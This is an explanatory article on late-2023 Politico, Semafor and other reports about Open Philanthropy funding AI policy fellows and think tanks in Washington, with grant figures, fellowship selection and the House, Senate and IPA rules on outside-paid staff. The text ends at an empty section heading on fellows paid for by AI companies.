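# The late-2023 press reports on effective altruist funding in Washington AI policy

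## Who was paying for AI policy work in Washington in 2023?

In the last three months of 2023, Politico and other news outlets reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of artificial intelligence (AI) specialists across Washington, in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico also reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank the foundation supported, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. The stories contributed to a much broader claim that effective altruists had captured US AI policy, which senators, officials and newspapers were still repeating in 2026.

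### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape in Silicon Valley and at Oxford University in the 2010s, and its followers first worked on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), an article for the news site Semafor. They usually compared causes by how much good an extra dollar would do in each.

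That habit led part of the movement to AI. Far more people could live in the future than are alive today. If their lives count as much as present ones, then an event that ended humanity would be far worse than any disaster that left survivors to rebuild, and even a small cut in its probability would be worth a great deal of money. This outlook is called longtermism, and many longtermists put "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, near the top of the list of such events. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, because a system that helped someone start a pandemic would kill people who are alive now. A common distinction is therefore between catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or great destruction, and existential risk, the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.

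By 2023 being associated with effective altruism had become a liability. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a month later police in the Bahamas arrested its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest backers, on US fraud charges. Politico published the first of the stories, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, during his trial in New York, and described effective altruism as the movement he had made famous. Some people who had been involved in EA were distancing themselves from it. Daniel Colson had once co-directed a project to start EA groups at every college, but by 2023 he ran an AI policy group and, Matsakis wrote, was trying to separate himself from the movement.

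Open Philanthropy (since November 2025, Coefficient Giving) drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, then its head, called the couple its "current primary funders" in a 2018 blog post, *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, and hoped to work with many other donors in the long run. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated possible recipients and recommended grants, but the money usually came from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The same grant can therefore appear on both organisations' websites, and recipients' tax records tend to show Good Ventures as the donor. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, by Matsakis's count. It also paid for work on global health, farm animals and scientific research.

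Open Philanthropy published its reasons for some of its larger grants, and the fullest account among the Washington grants is *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, from January 2019. The foundation's staff expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the results would depend on how well officials understood the technology. They feared that national security circles cared too much about staying ahead of rivals and too little about accidents and arms races. One of their doubts about the grant was that regulation of AI might be premature, and that a new think tank might do harm by attracting it. That doubt reads oddly beside the later press coverage. Whatever the foundation wanted by 2023, it did not begin its Washington spending with a plan to bring in regulation quickly.

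### The fellowship and the think tanks

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains technology specialists and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, usually paying their salaries. It began as Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship and became a separate nonprofit in 2022. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had recruited staff for a think tank, had noticed that people with technical knowledge seldom got policy jobs because they had no policy experience. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that Open Philanthropy incubated the programme while he ran it independently.

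Horizon fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made, then look for a host. Under the rules in Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, staff introduced candidates to hiring managers, but candidates had to win a place themselves, and those who failed left the programme. The placement lasts up to two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

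Open Philanthropy listed fifteen fellows in the first cohort (2022). Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Five worked on biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks) rather than AI. Open Philanthropy's published biographies show a mixed group. A physicist from the chip company NVIDIA went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and a computer scientist who had studied algorithmic fairness joined a project on equity in civic technology.

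The funder and the organiser described their aims differently. Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. It hoped to enlarge the community of people working where US policy met its own "longtermism-motivated work". Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Both accounts can be true, since a funder may hope that trained people will share its concerns without anyone instructing them to.

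RAND is a much older and larger nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government on defence and many domestic subjects since the 1940s. Its first link to Moskovitz and Tuna was unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* records that Good Ventures paid RAND $103,000 in 2014 for a study of marijuana legalisation. The large gifts came after Jason Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. Matheny had directed the US intelligence community's research agency and worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Politico called him a luminary of effective altruism.

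He had also been the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security. Its founding team included veterans of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Zwetsloot worked there before he started Horizon. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy, had a looser tie to the foundation. A spokesperson told Politico that CNAS took money from many sources and held no institutional positions. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* describes a $101,187 grant to CNAS for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on avoiding military miscalculation.

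### The grants

Most of Politico's figures match the funder's own, and where they differ, the funder's totals are higher. Politico's reporting on CSET matches the 2019 page. Good Ventures lists two later grants to CSET, one in its entry for January 2021 and the other in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The sources for RAND are Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and entry for the biosecurity gift.

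| Recipient | Date | Politico's figure | Funder's figure | Source of funder's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, launch | January 2019 | $55 million | $55,000,000 over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET, general support | January 2021 | none | $8,000,000 | Good Ventures |
| CSET, general support | August 2021 | $42 million | $38,920,000 over three years | Good Ventures |
| First fellowship cohort | January 2022 | nearly $3 million | $2,869,940 | Open Philanthropy |
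| Center for AI Safety | late 2022 | $5.2 million | – | – |
| RAND, emerging technology | April 2023 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND, biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million | $14,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, emerging technology | October 2023 | none | $10,500,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Politico's figure of $42 million for CSET matches the one in an article on CSET's own website. The three grants Open Philanthropy lists total $101.9 million, while Politico reported $97 million. The gap is wider for RAND, where Politico reported more than $15 million and Open Philanthropy's figures total $30 million, partly because it made another gift later in the month the article appeared. Open Philanthropy does not explain why its biosecurity figure is $4 million higher than Politico's, though a later addition to the gift would account for the difference.

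Politico's description of the April gift to RAND needs more correction than the amount. It reported that the money was for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of Open Philanthropy's funding programme for AI. The foundation left the spending to Matheny's discretion, and he put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. A gift on those terms gives the donor less control over what researchers study than a commissioned report would. It also means the recipient's views matter a good deal, and Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny before.

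The Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The amount is right, but Horizon almost certainly recorded it as income in 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that draws on donors' tax returns, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The total, $11,937,990, is exactly Horizon's entire income for 2022 in the filings reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Charities must also calculate how far each donor's gifts exceed 2 percent of their total support, and the figure in Horizon's 2022 filing, $11,599,230, is exactly what a single gift of $11,837,990 would produce.

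Horizon entered 2023 as a legally independent body with about $11.8 million, all of it from the two donors linked to Open Philanthropy. It spent $4.2 million that year. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation's launch grants gave Horizon "some runway" and that it now had to raise money widely. The Chronicle named two other supporters. One of them, the Maurice Amado Foundation, gave $10,000 in 2023, according to Grantable.

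After that, it is impossible to tell from these filings how dependent Horizon remained on its first funder. Horizon took in $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. The largest donors that Grantable lists for 2024 are National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which both manage donor-advised funds, accounts through which people can give without their names appearing in these records. Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation under 2022, an amount too large to fit within Horizon's income for that year.

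### Congress in the autumn of 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI one of the most discussed subjects in Congress. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives and researchers. The September forum was private. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI.

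Few of the people working on such plans had a technical background, and Congress had closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government at under 1 percent and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Founders Pledge was raising money for Horizon and had reason to stress the shortage of expertise, but Politico found that the network's critics and supporters agreed the shortage existed. Offices that wanted a specialist had little money to hire one, and they did not have to pay a fellow's salary.

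The experts who reached Congress disagreed about what it should worry about, and one camp gave priority to catastrophic risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" signed by leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, especially biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

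The other camp wanted Congress to deal with the bias, loss of privacy, false information and copyright infringement that AI systems were already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential dangers was "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called that focus speculative science fiction. The American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives were among the groups behind a Capitol Hill briefing on civil rights and AI in late September. Raji thought this alliance had far less money and coordination than the network around Open Philanthropy.

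Part of the dispute was about evidence, since nobody had yet seen an AI catastrophe and critics asked how anyone could estimate its likelihood. The rest was about how much attention each kind of danger should get. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that analysts could and should discuss both at once. Venkatasubramanian replied, in effect, that analysts might manage this but Congress would not, because lawmakers would make one serious attempt to deal with technology and then move on. In his view, every hearing about extinction used up time needed for a privacy law, and it mattered a great deal who was paying the experts advising Congress.

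The two camps did not cover everyone. CSET had researchers who concentrated on present harms, and Open Philanthropy told Politico that many of its grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Some people thought the government should mostly stay out of the way. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous".

The main reports appeared in this order:

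- 13 October 2023: Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.
- 20 October: Semafor described a crop of new AI policy groups in Washington, most of them with links to effective altruism.
- 3 December: Politico reported that large technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.
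- 15–16 December: Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order.
- Later in December: news outlets covered a letter from leaders of the House Science Committee that questioned how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, planned to fund AI safety research.

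## What did the October 2023 reports say about the AI fellows?

Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on 13 October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He also reported that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on the long-term risks of AI, and that critics feared this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Bordelon had good evidence, much of it from public websites, for where the fellows worked and who paid them, but much less for what they did in those jobs.

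### Where the fellows worked

Bordelon named four senators with Horizon fellows on their staff. He called three of them, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's "top three lieutenants on AI legislation". That description was fair, because the three led the first AI Insight Forum with Schumer, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *READ OUT* of the event. The fourth was Richard Blumenthal, who was working with Josh Hawley on a plan for AI licensing. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

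The article also reported that current and former fellows worked at two committees, three departments and several think tanks. Bordelon relied heavily on the fellows' biographies on Horizon's website. Readers can partly check the article's account against Open Philanthropy's list of the 2022 fellows and a few other sources.

| Host | What Politico reported | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
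| Senator Heinrich | A fellow working on AI or biosecurity | Open Philanthropy lists an AI fellow from 2022 who covered technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus |
| Senator Rounds | A fellow working on AI or biosecurity | – |
| Senator Young | A fellow working on AI or biosecurity | Young's office said the fellow worked mainly on biotechnology |
| Senator Blumenthal | An AI fellow who had just left OpenAI | – |
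| Senate Commerce Committee | Current or former AI fellow | Open Philanthropy lists an AI fellow from 2022 with the subcommittee on space and science |
| House Science Committee | Current or former AI fellow | – |
| Department of Homeland Security | Current or former AI fellow | Open Philanthropy lists an AI fellow from 2022 at the department's cybersecurity agency |
| Department of Defense | Current or former AI fellow | Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity fellow from 2022 |
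| State Department | Current or former AI fellow | – |
| RAND and CSET | Current or former AI fellows | The Chronicle of Philanthropy names RAND as a host, and Open Philanthropy lists a 2022 fellow at CSET |

Open Philanthropy's list stops at the 2022 class, so the blanks are no reason to doubt Politico.

Open Philanthropy did pay for these fellows, though in different ways in different years. For the 2022 class, it recommended grants to individual fellows and to some of their hosts. Horizon later paid fellows itself, at first with money from donors linked to Open Philanthropy.

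Bordelon's list covered "current and former" fellows. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a newsletter for Fortune, repeated the list four days later but left out "former". Someone who had finished the fellowship and taken a permanent government job would normally be on the government's payroll, so the omission affects how many people inside government a reader would think Open Philanthropy was still paying that October.

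Most of the Senate placements were also recent. In 2022 only one fellow went to a senator's own office, Heinrich's. Open Philanthropy told congressional applicants in the next round to expect placements starting in February or July 2023, so the fellows with Rounds, Young and Blumenthal had probably been there for eight months at most when the article appeared.

Young's reply weakens one of the four cases, because having a fellow who spends most of the week on biotechnology is poor evidence of who was advising Young on AI. Bordelon had called biosecurity "a closely related issue", and the fear of AI-assisted biological weapons does connect it to AI.

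The fellow in Blumenthal's office looked more suspicious because Bordelon mentioned his previous job at OpenAI and the senator's licensing plan in the same sentence. Bordelon did not report that the fellow had written any of the plan, though a reader could easily assume it. In November the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, whether hiring people from AI companies gave those companies undue influence. Zwetsloot, who had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor, said that some former employees were "quite critical based on what they've seen there". That is plausible in general, but it leaves open what this fellow thought about licensing.

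Bordelon's most direct evidence of access was photographs of two Horizon fellows at the closed AI Insight Forum in September. Senator Martin Heinrich's office counted 22 outside experts at the event, from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts. The photographs place the fellows in the room with them, but senators routinely bring aides to meetings, and a picture cannot show what advice a fellow gave before or afterwards.

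Open Philanthropy listed drafting legislation, preparing for hearings, educating members of Congress and building coalitions among the duties of Horizon's congressional fellows. A fellow who handled AI for one of the senators leading the work on it presumably had some effect on the result, but Bordelon did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia, and that one had helped to run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. These examples had little to do with human extinction, but Zwetsloot chose them himself and did not connect any of them with the Senate offices in the article.

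### How Horizon chose its fellows

A funder can influence policy without giving orders by picking people who already agree with it. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs or assign fellows to offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire linked to the conservative Daily Caller website, also printed his reply. Levine added that Horizon's founders had started as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

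Open Philanthropy appears to have screened applicants for the first class, judging by its recruitment material. In 2021 it told them that, apart from suitable seniority, it would mainly look for sufficient alignment with its longtermist interests and priorities, aptitude for policy work, and some relevant expertise. It also asked them to explain how their interests and plans fitted its goals.

One prospective applicant asked how the programme would differ from TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, two established schemes that place technical specialists in government. The organisers replied that a fellow's experience would be much the same in all three, but that they particularly wanted to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

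The wording was looser a year later. According to a document from August 2022, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risk, but it did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. Open Philanthropy invited applications for that round from people with "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of AI, biotechnology and similar technologies, so expertise alone was apparently enough. That round produced the 2023 class, which probably included most of the Senate fellows in Politico's article.

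In 2021, sharing the funder's priorities clearly helped an applicant. But Horizon's denial may well be accurate for the rounds it has run on its own, and a person can care about catastrophic risk without being an effective altruist or supporting licensing.

Levine's answer also left open whether Open Philanthropy decided what the consultants screened for, even if they did all the screening. The foundation kept some formal control after placement too. Under rules it published in 2022, a fellow could stay for a second term only if the foundation, the fellow and the host all agreed.

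The fellows' backgrounds varied despite this preference. According to the biographies that Open Philanthropy published, three of the fifteen fellows from 2022 had worked at centres devoted largely to existential or long-term risk: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk. All three went to think tanks. None of the five fellows in Congress or federal agencies listed a job at such a centre.

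Another fellow had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that wanted Congress to deal with present harms. Short biographies can't show everything the fellows believed, and Open Philanthropy had advertised on the EA Forum, where readers were more likely than most people to share its concerns. Still, it probably would have chosen a different group of fifteen if it had wanted only people who shared those concerns.

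The written procedure supports Horizon's claim that it does not assign fellows to offices. Congressional candidates trained full-time with a partner organisation for three weeks, then had three weeks to interview in person and find a host. Staff helped candidates identify possible hosts and coached them for interviews. According to Open Philanthropy, all fifteen finalists in the first round found a place. Any office could turn a candidate down, but staff could still steer candidates towards one office and away from another.

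The Washington Examiner reported that by 2025 Horizon had put nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum".

A source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. The Examiner also noted that some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome AI regulation. The essays are better evidence than the anonymous source, since anyone can check them. But the newspaper found another link between Horizon and the wider network in Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

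### The headline and the experts

Politico's headline that a network of AI advisers "took over Washington" went well beyond Bordelon's evidence. He found Horizon fellows working for four of the hundred senators. The fellows were temporary staff, and the senators were free to ignore them. They were still better placed than that number suggests, because three of the senators were leading the Senate's work on AI and the fourth had one of its most ambitious AI proposals. Bordelon showed that a foundation had gained good access to people writing AI policy, but not that its views had prevailed.

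The subheading described a network that wanted to put "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda. That description had some basis, since Open Philanthropy prioritized catastrophic risk and had published its reasons. It fits the fellows less well, because the first class worked on a range of subjects.

Bordelon himself was more careful, writing that the fellows were "closely tied to a powerful influence network". Their shared funder justifies that description. Other outlets soon dropped the distinction between the fellows and the network. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the fellows were working in government and think tanks to shift attention to existential risk, a claim about their purpose that Bordelon had not established.

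Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but Horizon had announced on social media in August that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It also published their biographies. Bordelon added the connection between those biographies and the money behind them.

His choice of experts favoured the critics. The two AI researchers he relied on most, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, both thought the concern about extinction was misplaced. The New American, a right-wing magazine that summarised the article the next day, repeated Raji's prediction that this concern would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the funding as a conflict of interest.

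The replies came mostly from spokespeople for the organisations under scrutiny. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, had signed the statement on extinction in May, but Bordelon quoted neither. An article about a powerful funder will naturally give its critics plenty of room, but this one could leave readers thinking that AI researchers were on one side and billionaires and companies on the other, when the researchers disagreed with one another.

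### Semafor's report on new think tanks

A week later, on 20 October, Semafor published Louise Matsakis's article on several AI policy groups that had recently appeared in Washington. Unlike Horizon, which said it took no policy positions, these groups were openly trying to influence lawmakers. Some wanted limits on the development of advanced AI or tighter restrictions on computer chip exports to China. Matsakis reported that most of them had links to effective altruism. The links varied, and she could trace money from Open Philanthropy to only one of the three new groups she described in detail.

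That group was the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had begun publishing research in late September on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It was funded by Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Matsakis also reported, based on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that IAPS was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Neither organisation answered her request for comment.

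The similarly named Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) had started in August under Daniel Colson, the former organiser of EA student groups. It published research and opinion polls, which Axios and Vox had reported on, and said it had met two dozen lawmakers and planned to start formal lobbying. Colson was mainly worried about superintelligence. He asked what would happen "when you take GPT-4 and scale it up by a billion", and argued that a system that powerful could destabilise the world. He said his first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance, which leaves open whether AIPI had a connection to Moskovitz.

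Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had not appeared in the press before. Eric Gastfriend, one of its founders, ran an online addiction treatment company with his father and had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. He told Matsakis that he was paying for the whole project himself. The group planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy", according to a job advertisement.

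Matsakis's opening description of the new think tanks as "funded by people like" Moskovitz therefore fits IAPS much better than the other two. She was right that the founders of AIPI and ARI had a background in effective altruism, but a wealthy person who spends his own money on some of the same concerns as Open Philanthropy is not part of the foundation's operation.

Matsakis also reported that the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, had recently registered its first federal lobbyist. That registration, which she found in a public filing, is stronger evidence of an attempt to change policy than anything in the Horizon fellows' biographies.

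Semafor prints its reporters' opinions under a separate heading, and there Matsakis argued that IAPS and AIPI might disagree on specifics but came from the same broad ideological tradition, mainly concerned with what happens if AI replaces humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. She thought there were good arguments against making that concern the main focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside "this bubble".

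## May outsiders pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies?

Outsiders may pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies, but the rules differ. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The House and the Senate admit outside-funded fellows under their own ethics rules. Politico's October article confused the two sets of rules and said that the 1970 Act let nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. The Act allows this at agencies but not in Congress. Fortune (2023) repeated Politico's claim in Lazzaro's newsletter.

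### Staff on loan to federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets someone work in a federal agency for a few years while still employed by an outside organisation. Congress passed it to strengthen state and local government, and agencies at first used it mainly to send their own staff to the states. From 1975 they mostly used it to bring in people from colleges and universities, according to *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

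The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, oversees the programme. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) and the guidance in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an assignment to an agency works like this:

1. A manager at the agency decides to bring someone in. The agency does not need OPM's approval.
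2. The agency checks that the outside employer qualifies. Universities, federally funded research centres and state, local and tribal governments can all send staff. A nonprofit can do so if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. Once one agency has certified a nonprofit, other agencies can rely on that decision.
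3. The agency checks that the person has worked for that employer for at least 90 days in a career position.
4. The agency, the employer and the person sign an agreement that covers the duties, the pay and the conflict-of-interest laws. It can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.
5. The person starts work, either on detail, which means staying on the employer's payroll, or through a temporary federal appointment, which means moving to the agency's.

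The 90-day rule is a better fit for a professor who plans to return to campus than for a fellow whom a nonprofit has hired for a government placement. OPM also tells agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers, and not to offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow.

The agency and the home employer can negotiate who pays. The four agencies examined in GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) used only details, in which the home employer keeps paying the salary and the agency can repay all, some or none of it. OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay more. An official on an outside payroll may therefore cost the outside employer nothing. For instance, when Ben Buchanan of CSET went to work at the White House, Georgetown University paid him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected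 nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

People on detail must obey many of the same ethics laws as federal employees. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lists these laws, and the most relevant one bars them from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. The list also includes the general ban on outside pay for government work, although the Act allows the home employer to keep paying the salary. Some must also file financial disclosure reports, depending on the post.

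These laws guard against financial conflicts of interest much better than against the influence of donors' ideas. A RAND researcher on detail could not help an agency decide whether to give RAND a contract. But the conflict-of-interest law would not stop the same researcher from arguing for a policy that one of RAND's donors favoured, unless somebody's finances were at stake.

Nobody keeps a complete central record of these assignments. Agencies keep their own copies of the agreements and since 1997 have not had to send them to OPM, which gets reports only if it asks. GAO found that OPM did not know how often the government used the programme, and that the Defense Department could not tell whether some of its components used it.

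GAO recommended that OPM collect complete data, and OPM refused. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program?* reports that OPM argued new reporting would be a burden and might discourage agencies from using the programme. GAO replied that OPM's database probably missed a large share of the outsiders on detail.

In the data GAO could find, each of the four agencies took in fewer than 100 people a year between 2016 and 2020, under 1 percent of its civilian workforce. But reporters in 2023 had no central list they could use to count the officials on loan from organisations that Open Philanthropy supported.

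### Fellows in the House and Senate

Whether the 1970 Act covers congressional offices depends on its definition of a "federal agency". The U.S. Code includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not mention the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with a library or a budget office. Both chambers also have their own rules for fellows. Politico's mistake pointed readers to the wrong safeguards, but it did not make the fellowships improper.

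In 1977 the House banned private support for members' official work, after a commission called for a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. Its ethics committee then decided to treat free labour the same as money. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage. The fellow must belong to an established mid-career programme and usually stays on an employer's payroll.

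An office must not give fellows any work that would benefit their sponsor, directly or indirectly, apart from what the fellows learn. In the manual's example, the House Science Committee may accept a scientist whose pharmaceutical company pays her to spend a year there, if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. This condition is looser than the rule, which also covers indirect benefits, and the difference could matter a lot for a fellow who advises on a whole industry.

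House members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. Fellows on an outside payroll are not House employees and may not use House business cards. The House Ethics Committee acknowledges that it technically cannot enforce House rules on them, and recommends that offices get them to agree to behave properly.

The Senate requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone from outside government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the work lasts more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who is paying the person and how much. The supervisor files the report when the work begins, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves.

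In the Senate, as in the House, the fellowship must be mainly educational, and the supervising senator decides whether it is, according to guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). In 2021, fellows who earned at least $132,552 also had to disclose their finances. Most Horizon fellows were paid $105,000 in 2023, which would have been well below that threshold.

The Senate's conflict-of-interest rule bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them. They must also avoid even the appearance of a conflict with their duties to a private sponsor. The Project On Government Oversight's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes the rule and reports that senators did not always follow it.

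POGO read all 2,014 forms on Senate fellows that were publicly available in April 2016. About 27 percent lacked the name of the fellow's funder, and about 24 percent lacked the amount. Some senators had filed nothing. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, listed 87 former congressional fellows, of whom slightly fewer than half had worked in the Senate. POGO could find no paperwork for 76 percent of those Senate fellows. The forms existed only on paper, in an office that opened during business hours. The House did not require anyone to report who paid its fellows, so it had no forms.

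Some of the conflicts POGO described were much more direct than anything Politico reported about Horizon. The contractor that ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory had paid for at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. Alexander was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that set the laboratory's budget for part of that time, and he became the subcommittee's chairman in 2015. POGO called one of these fellowships a potential violation of Senate ethics rules.

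The rules are harder to apply to Horizon. The Senate's phrase "company or industry" does not obviously describe a foundation that wants lawmakers to worry about catastrophic risk. The House's wording covers any sponsoring organisation, but an office would still have to decide whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress adopts a policy it likes. If it always did, no charity could pay for a fellow who worked on the subject it cared about.

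### Why Congress relies on fellows

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study complicated technologies for its committees. Over 23 years the OTA produced about 750 reports, which were approved by a board that gave both parties equal weight, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress closed the OTA in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year at the time, or about $45 million in today's money. The 1970 Act still lists the OTA as a federal agency, so Congress could have used the Act to borrow AI researchers for it if it had survived.

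In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team to take over some of the OTA's work, and the team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

As legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, Travis Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. According to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016.

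It is hard to solve the problem by hiring, because office budgets are tight and AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress when their fellowships ended, but just under a third could. Kosar pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. An office that depends on fellows can therefore fail to build lasting expertise, even if it has an expert every year.

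### The fellows that AI companies helped to pay for

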